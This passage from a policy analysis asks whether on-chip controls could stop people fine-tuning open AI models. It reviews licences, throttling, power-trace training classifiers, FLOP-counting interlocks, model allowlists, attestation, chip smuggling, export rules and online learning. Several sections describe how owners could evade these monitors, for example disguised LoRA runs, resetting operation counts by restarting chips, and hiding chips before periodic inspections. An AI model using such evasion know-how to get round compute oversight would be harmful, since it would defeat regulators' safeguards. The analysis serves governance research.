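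A very low limit would be even less workable if the chip itself enforced it. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs as many operations in two hours as the LoRA job required, whether it is training a model or answering questions. Over a year of steady use, it performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, enough for some 4,500 such jobs. A chip that stopped after one job's worth of operations would interrupt a hospital's chatbot several times a day, unless it could detect that the chatbot wasn't being trained.

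## Whether a chip can recognise and refuse fine-tuning

To stop fine-tuning without stopping everything else, a chip would have to detect training and apply a rule about which training to allow. Engineers have proposed several mechanisms that might do part of this, but mostly for very large training runs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, think it easier and more desirable to govern the handful of companies at the frontier than the many startups and academics who use AI chips. A useful test of each mechanism is therefore how it would handle a small job, such as the LoRA run described earlier, which fine-tunes a public 70-billion-parameter model on one H100 in about two hours.

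Ansari rates how close each mechanism is to working. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Operating licences | Near-term with existing security features; requires R&D to withstand a serious adversary |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
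| Limits on linked chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Classifying what a chip is doing | Deployable now with cooperative users; near-term against evasion |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Certificates from a flexHEG processor | Requires R&D |
| Attestation of what a chip ran | Requires R&D |

### Switching a chip off or slowing it down

A chip with an operating licence checks whether the licence is genuine and still valid. It doesn't examine the work, so the LoRA run would go ahead like any other. *Part II*, the technical volume of Petrie and Aarne's work on flexHEG (2025), gives the example of a three-month licence. In that time, the owner of one H100 could do more than a thousand such runs.

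Even an expired licence might not stop the LoRA run. In RAND's "offline licensing" scheme, as Ansari describes it, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal computing performance. At that speed, a 10^26 FLOP run on 20,000 chips would take 40 years instead of five months, while the LoRA run would take about eight days.

Another design would stop the chip altogether. It scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip can't work without. Each block has an allowance that runs down with use, and it shuts off its circuitry if nobody renews the allowance. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Shutting down the chip would prevent fine-tuning, but it would also stop everything else the chip does, including running the hospital's chatbot.

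Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator could renew licences only for owners who show they have followed the rules. Licensing would then help enforce the rules, but the regulator would need another mechanism to check whether owners had complied.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes slowing AI work while leaving the chip switched on. The design restricts parts of the memory system that language models depend on, such as the cache, a small store of fast memory on the chip. In simulations of NVIDIA's A100, cutting one of these resources to an eighth reduced a language model's speed by up to 80%. Most of the other programs in the tests slowed much less. The design needs negligible extra circuitry and lets the chip change speed almost at once.

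They leave the decision about when to slow the chip to a separate trigger, which could come from a detector on the chip or from an outside authority. An 80% cut would stretch the LoRA run from two hours to about ten, if training slowed as much as inference did in their simulations.

One result from Ma and colleagues might make a trigger unnecessary. A model reads a prompt many tokens at a time but writes its answer one token at a time, and cutting the chip's cache slowed reading by 80% and writing by only 3%. Training also processes many tokens at once, so it would probably slow down about as much as reading does. A chip with a permanently restricted cache might then be poor at training but still good at writing answers. This is a guess, because they didn't simulate training. The restriction would also make long prompts slow to process, and someone willing to wait could still fine-tune a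 model overnight.

### Limiting how many chips can work together

Large training runs need fast connections between chips, so a manufacturer could limit these runs by restricting those connections. Ansari describes a proposal to limit communication outside a pre-approved group of chips to less than one gigabyte a second. The proposal began with a US Commerce Department request for comment. RAND's "fixed set" proposal is similar. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections so that a chip could exchange data only with approved partners.

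The LoRA run uses one chip, so none of this affects it. Adapting a trillion-parameter model takes about eight chips, the number in an ordinary server. A limit that stopped those eight from working together would also stop people from running the model. The restriction would apply to changes as large as Cursor's.

The restriction might not stop even all of those. In reinforcement learning, chips spend most of their time writing attempts, and separate groups of chips can do this if they regularly receive the updated weights. At one gigabyte a second, sending all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each takes over two minutes, but sending a 26-megabyte adapter, like the one Dettmers and colleagues trained for a smaller model, takes a fraction of a second. Ansari also cites warnings that the restriction is becoming less useful as developers learn to train models over slower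 connections.

### Detecting training from power and activity

Training leaves physical traces that software can learn to recognise from measurements such as power use, without access to the model or its data. Training on a text uses roughly three times as much energy as just running the model on it, because training adds a backward pass. Each training step ends with a weight update, during which the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory.

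Ansari reports that classifiers of this kind identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the data came from cooperative users. In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to fool them. Researchers have since begun running such tests.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used a classifier to detect training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including temperature, power and memory use. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop graphics card to the most powerful data-centre chips. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and then trained the classifier to recognise them.

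The final classifier was 98.2% accurate overall. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, even when its training data did not include that disguise. It did worst on a disguised LoRA run designed by someone who had studied an earlier version. It caught only 43% of that training when the disguise was missing from its training data, though it caught every disguise the data included.

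Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200, a newer version of the H100. The chip's owner can't falsify readings from an inspector's own probe. Using five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, a classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data.

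Disguised LoRA was again the hardest to detect, at 48% to 88%. LoRA changes so few numbers that the update at the end of each step is very brief. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule based on the short dip in power during an update, and detection rose to at least 98%.

The lower figures are for single five-second recordings, but a two-hour job contains about 1,400 of these, so a monitor that watched continuously would have many chances to catch it. Repeated checks would help less if the disguise works consistently for certain models. They could also raise many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings that contained no training. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips doing permitted work would have about 300 false alarms at any moment. A regulator could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more training.

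In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguises also reduced the rate of training by 28–69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. This is a serious problem for a company whose training run already takes five months, but someone fine-tuning a model in three hours would still finish in under ten, even with the largest slowdown.

Both methods need hardware that the owner can't interfere with. An external probe needs an inspector who can install and protect it, which is practical in a supervised data centre but hardly practical in a private office. The chip's own readings could work anywhere in principle, but Rahman and Tajdari assume that the owner can't falsify those readings, replay old ones or replace the classifier, and they leave hardware engineers to ensure this.

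Even if someone solved all these problems, a chip that could refuse training would refuse the hospital's along with the hostile group's, because a power trace doesn't reveal what the model is learning. Refusing all training might suit chips sold only for inference, but anyone who wanted to fine-tune a model would need another chip or special permission.

### Counting operations across chips

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for flexHEG, suggested rules about both the type and the size of the computations a chip may run. Size is easier to check, and Petrie and Aarne work out in some detail how to do it.

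Their design relies on an "interlock", a component on the path by which data enters and leaves the AI chip. The interlocks in a cluster count operations together:

1. Each chip restarts, which clears its memory, and its interlock opens a new session with a count of zero.
2. The interlock adds up the operations that its own chip performs.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches a log, with a separate count for every session that could have contributed to the data.
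4. The receiving interlock copies any new sessions into its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. When a result leaves the cluster, the interlock can attach a signed certificate with the full log.

The total for a result is therefore:

total FLOP = sum, over all sessions in the log, of the highest count received from each

The separate counts prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back. With only a running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. With separate counts, it has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for the other chip. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that such a cluster exchanges.

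The count includes every operation that could have affected the result, so the certificate for the LoRA run would show about the same total as one for two hours of busy chatbot use.

The interlock may not be well placed to observe a small job. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place to add one to existing machines is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. From there it can monitor work spread over many servers, but a LoRA run on one chip doesn't need to send data to other servers. The card might be able to read the chip's memory directly, though Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify what it reads.

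### Loading a downloaded model

A developer could get around the count by training a model up to the limit, saving it, restarting the chips and loading the half-finished model as if it were ordinary data. The count would then start again from zero.

To close the loophole, Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock record a hash of any data that comes from outside. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The owner would then have to wait before using the data, unless an auditor stated that people, rather than an earlier computation, had produced it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month wait, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 by restarting ten times would need at least 30 months. Small amounts of data could enter freely, but the interlock would track the total.

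Petrie and Aarne have training data and users' messages in mind. We are inferring from their published design how these rules would affect a downloaded model.

The 70-billion-parameter model fills 35 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, and the file counts as a large block of outside data under the interlock. It would also fail an audit that checks whether data is human-made, because it was produced by an earlier computation of about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

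An auditor could instead certify that the file was a known public model and include its original training computation in the count. But the LoRA run would add so little to that total that it would push the model over the limit only if the limit were just above the original 6.3 × 10^24.

The waiting rule would do little about older models. An owner can satisfy it by showing that the hash existed long enough ago, for example in a public record, so a popular model released last year would pass immediately. The owner could then fine-tune it on the same chip and use the result there without loading a new file. The rule would mainly delay new releases and models modified elsewhere, including a hospital's update from another site.

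The training data might not attract attention either. Ten million tokens of text take up about 45 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the model at 16 bits per weight. Ten examples would be no larger than a few emails. Any limit on unexplained data strict enough to block them would also stop people from typing questions to a chatbot.

A stricter rule would have the chip refuse any weights it didn't recognise. This would prevent someone from fine-tuning an unapproved model, but it would also prevent them from running it, because both begin by loading the same file. The chip could block only the fine-tuning if it could also detect training. It would also have to distinguish weights from other large files, such as a hospital's archive of scans. If it couldn't, it could reliably block unapproved weights only by refusing all large files that nobody had vouched for.

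### Lists of approved models

To refuse unknown weights, a chip would need a list of approved ones. It would compute the hash of a file and load the file only if the hash was on the list.

An adapter is a separate file, so adding one doesn't change the hash of the original weights, and a chip that checks only that hash would run an approved model with an unapproved adapter. If the owner merged the adapter into the weights and saved the result as one file, the hash would change and the chip would refuse it, even though the merged model would behave almost identically to the unmerged version. A workable list therefore has to cover adapters and combinations of adapters as well as base models.

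The chip would also have to catch adapters that never arrive as files. Someone could load an approved model, train an adapter on the chip and use it straight away, so the chip would have to keep checking the numbers in use after loading. A check based on size wouldn't find an adapter as small as the 26-byte one that Morris and colleagues trained. The chip would need to follow how the software was using each number.

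Someone would then have to maintain the list. Rounding a model's weights to fit a smaller chip changes the hash even without further training, so each rounded version would need its own entry. With more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone, a regulator would either approve most of them without much scrutiny or leave many harmless ones unusable. The hospital would need new approval each time it updated its model.

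A list of approved models still makes sense for a chip that runs only a few products. For example, a company could sell a medical device that accepts only the company's own model and adapters. Such a list makes much less sense for a general-purpose chip whose owner wants to use open models freely.

### Lists of approved computations

The chip could instead have a list of approved activities. Kimpson (2026) tested something close to this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The chip's owner declares in advance what the chip will do, and an inspector records its electrical current while it does those things. Software then monitors the current and raises an alarm if it differs from the recordings. Unlike the classifiers, this method needs no examples of forbidden training.

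On one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid within declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the chip was busy for only 28 minutes of that time, so the test is weak evidence of how often a busy chatbot would cause false alarms.

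The tests used a model with only 168 million parameters and didn't include the disguised LoRA runs that the earlier classifiers handled poorly. The method also depends heavily on the original recordings. When Kimpson left out the current drawn while reading prompts, the software flagged all prompt reading as suspicious. When the recordings included some training, the software could stop detecting hidden training without any sign of failure. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely and test the monitor regularly with known training.

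An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared non-AI work set off the alarm almost continuously, and so did a training run that discarded every update and left the model unchanged. Such frequent alarms may be acceptable in a data centre that runs the same few programs all day and has inspectors to investigate. A university laboratory, where people try new programs every week, would set off the alarm constantly.

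Petrie and Aarne propose examining the computation itself. One option is to let people use the chip only through approved software, which could leave out the functions needed for training. This would be fairly reliable, but programmers would have to adapt their work to what the software allowed.

They see more promise in having the owner's software declare each operation as the chip performs it. The flexHEG processor would check the declarations by recalculating a random sample of the results. It would then link the operations into a "compute graph", a record of which numbers went into which calculation. From this graph, it might be able to identify training directly by recognising the backward pass and the update to the weights or an adapter.

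Small jobs are easier to record in this way than large ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about ten kilobytes of records a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, too much for any one device to store for long. The two-hour LoRA run would produce only about 70 megabytes in total.

But no one has yet built a reliable way to interpret the records. Petrie and Aarne would begin with simpler checks, such as counting chips and operations, and list detecting training among the harder checks to develop later. They estimate that the language for describing computations and a system for checking the descriptions would take about 20 person-years to develop, and that more sophisticated rules would take at least another ten.

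If this worked, a chip could allow changes to one model but not another, or allow training only on data whose hash a regulator had approved. This is probably the closest any of these designs comes to separating the hospital from the hostile group. Someone would still have to inspect the hospital's private notes, or trust the hospital's description of them, before approving the data. Even then, the regulator would know little about how people would later use the model.

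### Proving what a chip ran

Some chips, including the H100, already have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that hides code and data from the rest of the machine. If the hospital fine-tuned the model there, the hardware could sign a record, called an attestation, of the software and data it loaded. An auditor with the detailed logs could then check whether the hospital had trained the model as it claimed.

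The hostile group would avoid using the TEE. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a TEE makes records harder to falsify but doesn't stop anyone from running different software without records. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a chip with gaps in its records. But if licences last three months, the group might finish its two-hour job long before the licence ran out.

TEEs have been weak at supporting work spread over several chips. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that NVIDIA's early version worked within one server but not across several. Ansari wrote a year later that such systems didn't yet support work on more than one GPU, but based this on an older flexHEG report, so newer chips may do better. The limitation matters a great deal for pre-training but hardly at all for the LoRA run, which fits on one chip. TEEs are therefore technically better suited to certifying small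 changes than large ones, if the person making the change wants a certificate.

Inspectors could also check afterwards for unreported training. Ansari describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which chips regularly save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on, and inspectors examine the logs of a sample of chips. If inspectors sampled 1% of all chips, they would almost certainly pick at least one from a 1,000-chip run, but they would have only about an 8% chance of picking one from an eight-chip run and a 1% chance of picking the single chip used for the LoRA run.

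All these mechanisms also have to withstand tampering by an owner with private access to the chip and plenty of time. NVIDIA's existing protections mainly defend cloud customers' data, and the company doesn't claim that they resist sophisticated physical attacks. The flexHEG enclosure would either show signs of tampering or destroy the chip when someone broke in. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per chip hard to estimate.

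Ansari finds that cost somewhat reassuring. A state might manage to alter a few chips in a specialised laboratory, but altering thousands one by one would be extremely expensive, and inspectors might find the evidence. This is a good defence against secret pre-training, which needs thousands of chips, but someone who wants to fine-tune a public model has to defeat the protections on only one.

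## How much usable hardware lies outside control

Manufacturers have already sold millions of AI chips that have no controls to defeat. A future regime would have to deal with these older chips, and it would probably also miss many gaming cards, smuggled chips and chips from manufacturers that refused to take part.

### The stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation takes three months, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running by then, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (November 2026) reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, total sales would have reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the autumn of 2026.

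Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases these figures on peak speeds with 8-bit numbers. The count covers only dedicated AI chips designed by NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out gaming cards but includes chips that their owners have retired. For most of the underlying estimates, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom.

Epoch AI thinks that the best-known AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs within Google and Meta) together had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and open-weight models. A regulator who supervised only those five developers would miss all the remaining computing power.

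### Chips sold before controls exist

If leading chip firms began developing on-chip mechanisms in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, based on Ansari's timetable of 18 months to four years. The mechanisms would take about four more years to become widespread, which would be between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

Companies will sell many more chips in the meantime. If the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would pass 200 million H100-equivalents by mid-2028, the earliest the mechanisms might be ready. Epoch AI doubts this growth can last, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Even if the total only doubled each year from the end of 2026, it would reach about 150 million by mid-2028.

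After four more years of doubling, these older chips would be about 6% of the total, which supports Gomes's argument for governing new production and waiting. But they would still amount to 150 million H100-equivalents, minus any that had worn out, and Scher and colleagues worry about absolute numbers of that sort. AI chips generally last for several years, and someone who wanted an uncontrolled chip would have good reason to look after an old one.

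Some new chips might also leave the factory with sabotaged controls. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors closely test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one sabotaged device if there were 1,000 of them, but less than a 1% chance if there were eight, which is enough for one server.

### Gaming cards and home computers

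Exempting consumer chips would leave out a large amount of hardware that Epoch AI doesn't count. According to MIRI's summary of its proposed agreement, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. On paper, then, a million such home computers have the capacity of 100,000 to 330,000 H100s.

Few owners of these machines will ever train a model, and many of the machines have too little memory for a large one. But by the earlier calculation, a good gaming card can fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model in under two hours, so a million of these cards could do about 12 million such jobs a day.

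Gomes notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them. The case for exempting this hardware from chip controls therefore depends on keeping the most dangerous weights off it.

### Smuggled and rented chips

American export controls are the best existing test of how many chips escape a set of rules. Gomes describes a network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, falsifying shipping papers to hide where they were going. At MIRI's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, or about $31,000 each, $160 million would buy around 5,000 H100s.

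Cases like this reveal only part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, but C4ADS thinks this is almost certainly an undercount, because it had only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

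Trade statistics suggest much larger amounts. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but the statistics alone can't prove it.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in those two years. At $31,000 each, the chips would have cost about $14 billion, so the Malaysian gap would account for less than a quarter of them. If each was about as fast as an H100, they made up roughly 2% of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

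The highest figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, where Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have ended up in China. That is enough power to run over a million H100s in eight-chip servers, although newer chips each draw more power and do more computation per watt.

Part of SemiAnalysis's evidence is that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Some of this difference is innocent, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it first went, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far more plausible for AI servers than for ordinary ones. SemiAnalysis keeps much of its other evidence for paying subscribers,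 so outsiders can't easily check the total.

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. Epoch AI leaves these out of its smuggling estimates because American rules generally allowed such rentals when it made the estimates. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million).

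The rental business became large. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion worth of NVIDIA hardware between 2022 and 2025, and Grunewald reports that it rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. The US government also suspected the company of smuggling.

### Export rules in late 2026

The United States both loosened and tightened its export controls on AI chips during 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, loosened them in January. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell H200-class chips to China.

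In May, BIS closed one way around the rules. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even one in another country.

BIS went much further on 19 November with a rule that, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, stops Chinese AI developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres. The rule also requires licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion, most of them in Southeast Asia. A few days later, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist.

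The rule still leaves gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Rhodium Group also doubts that the government will fully commit to enforcement, partly because China may retaliate.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would help officials find chips after export. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to show, as far as practicable, whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

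The department could choose from several methods, including inspections, statements by companies and location "pings". In a typical ping, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without getting another device to answer in its place.

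The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that chip tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this.

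The bill was not yet law in November 2026. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the defence bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October. Negotiators expected to release a final text in December.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the inspections would be "periodic" and needn't be random, so a smuggler could hide chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible, and short-notice inspections would be an easy improvement.

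Even a perfect location check would do little to control fine-tuning, because it doesn't reveal what the chip is running. The bill's requirement applies only to chips that go to a foreign country or change hands in one, so a hostile group that bought a server in Ohio and kept it there wouldn't have to report anything.

### Chips from other manufacturers

Which chips fall outside a regime depends on which countries join it. American controls can't directly govern chips Huawei makes in China, but MIRI's proposed agreement between the United States and China would cover them.

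Huawei's output is small by American standards. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales in the last quarter of 2025, puts Huawei's at 132,000 H100-equivalents and NVIDIA's at 2.96 million. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made in China, while 72% has gone to the United States. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

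How fast Chinese chip production grows could matter a great deal for the largest models. Rhodium Group estimates that, with strict enforcement of US controls, the computing power installed in the United States in 2030 would be 17 times the total available to Chinese firms if Chinese production grew slowly, but only five times if it grew quickly.

Huawei already makes more than enough chips for small changes to a model. The chips it sold in that one quarter have the computing power for about 1.6 million two-hour fine-tuning runs a day.

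### What a 1% leak allows

Suppose a regime controlled 99% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The other 1% would be 200,000, and each could complete 12 of the two-hour LoRA runs described earlier in a day:

200,000 × 12 = 2.4 million small fine-tunes a day

If the same chips worked together at 40% of their peak speed, they could also train one very large model. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take:

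10^27 / (200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

| Uncontrolled hardware | Small fine-tunes a day | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 12 | 79,000 years |
| 16 H100s, the most MIRI would leave unmonitored | 192 | 5,000 years |
| 5,000 H100s, about as many as $160 million buys | 60,000 | 16 years |
| 200,000, or 1% of sales to the end of 2025 | 2.4 million | 145 days |
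| 400,000, or 1% of estimated sales to autumn 2026 | 4.8 million | 72 days |

The large run would be much harder to carry out than these times suggest. Somebody would have to gather and connect the 200,000 chips. They would draw about 255 megawatts in ordinary H100 servers, before cooling, which is difficult to hide. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to do the same computation in 17 days. A regime with a 1% leak could therefore still keep secret developers well behind the leading companies.

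The same leak would make a ban on small changes almost useless, because the people who own the 200,000 chips don't need to find one another or share a building. Even if only one H100-equivalent in a million escaped control, those 20 could do 240 fine-tuning runs a day, and a hostile group might need only one run.

A gang in Europe can get a second-hand gaming card but can't use a smuggled chip in a Chinese company's data centre. So the largest leaks in computing power may matter less for small changes to a model than the many home computers that a control regime would probably leave alone.

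A 1% leak also becomes more serious for large training runs as the world's stock of chips grows. Training with 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would have taken 145 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, compared with only about 72 days for 1% of those sold by autumn 2026. This is a bigger problem for MIRI's fixed ceiling than for Aarne and Petrie's approach, because the leading companies' computing power is growing too.

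### Training spread over many sites

The large post-training runs that MIRI wants to ban use an amount of compute between that of a two-hour fine-tune and a frontier training run. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take 7 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and 730 days to perform 10^24. These estimates assume that the chips sustain 50% of their 8-bit peak, which is nearly 100% of their 16-bit peak. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the times would be about 18 days for 10^22 FLOP, six months for 10^23 and five years for 10^24.

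A developer could shorten these times by spreading the work over several sites. If they ran at that speed and lost nothing to slow connections, a hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each within MIRI's size limit, could together reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days and 10^25 in six months. Cursor's changes to Kimi K2.5 may have taken about that much compute.

Ansari therefore counts distributed training among the main threats to controls on computing. Software that recognises training from a chip's activity becomes less accurate when the work is spread across cloud companies, and each company's billing records show only its own part. Reinforcement learning, as described earlier, may be especially easy to divide. Because of the threat from distributed training, MIRI's agreement would restrict research on it.

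Spreading chips across a hundred sites may not help a cheat very much. Data moves far more slowly between buildings than between neighbouring chips, so training would take longer than calculated. The organisers would have to acquire 1,600 H100s, at a cost of about $50 million, without attracting attention, and keep the people at every site quiet. The network would need about 50 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Reaching it in 145 days would require 12,500 sites of the same size.

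Better distributed training methods would therefore weaken a ban on large post-training runs well before they let anyone secretly train a frontier model. They would hardly help the hostile group, which can already fine-tune on one machine.

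## What online learning does to the line between training and use

Compute thresholds and chip monitors treat training and use as separate jobs, so a regulator could restrict training and still let a hospital run its chatbot. Online learning merges the two jobs because the model trains while it is being used.

### How a model can learn from its users

The simplest method is to retrain the model very often. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that it handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of their scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for showing a suggestion is:

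0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's training pushes its model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that users supply the scores by accepting or rejecting suggestions. The training calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next. In September 2025 this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

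A company could instead keep one shared model and train a separate adapter for each customer. If doctors at the hospital corrected the chatbot's notes, only the hospital's adapter would change, and the company would load it whenever the hospital sent a request.

The third method, test-time training, changes the model's weights during a task. For example, before the model answers a question about a long document, the software might briefly train it on passages from that document. The software can then keep the changes or discard them. If it discards them, no new model file is left to inspect.

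Memory features don't change the model's weights. OpenAI says that a background process in ChatGPT called "dreaming" combines many past conversations into a memory that the model receives as context. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that if a model retrieves a harmful document, somebody can delete the document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

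### What companies were using by late 2026

Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, its larger coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and can release it within about five hours. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations.

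Online learning has come more slowly to general-purpose models. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, wrote that no AI lab had released one that could update itself through everyday use as a human brain does. The following summer, Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* counted more than 20 startups working on some form of continual learning. Memories and revised instructions were already spreading because they are cheap and easy to undo. Routine weight updates were harder because a company first needs ways to deal with poisoned data, forgotten skills and updates that make the model worse.

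The largest developers' releases don't clearly show a shift to online learning. Elon Musk announced in February 2026 that xAI's Grok 4.2 would improve every week from use and feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a shop's blog. But xAI could do this by fine-tuning in the usual way and releasing the result each week. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists information from users among the training data, which is also consistent with occasional retraining.

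Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Their rising scores don't show whether any weights changed, because good notes from earlier games could have the same effect. Cursor's models therefore remain the clearest public examples of weights that change with live use, although Cursor updates them in rounds rather than continuously.

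### What learning adds to the cost of an answer

A model with N weights uses 2N FLOP for the forward pass that generates a token, and learning from that token adds a backward pass. If the learning happens later or on other chips, as in Cursor's rounds, the software usually has to repeat the forward pass too.

| What happens to each token | FLOP, changing all weights | FLOP, changing an adapter |
|---|---|---|
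| The model answers | 2N | 2N |
| It answers and learns at once | 6N | 4N |
| It answers now and learns later | 8N | 6N |

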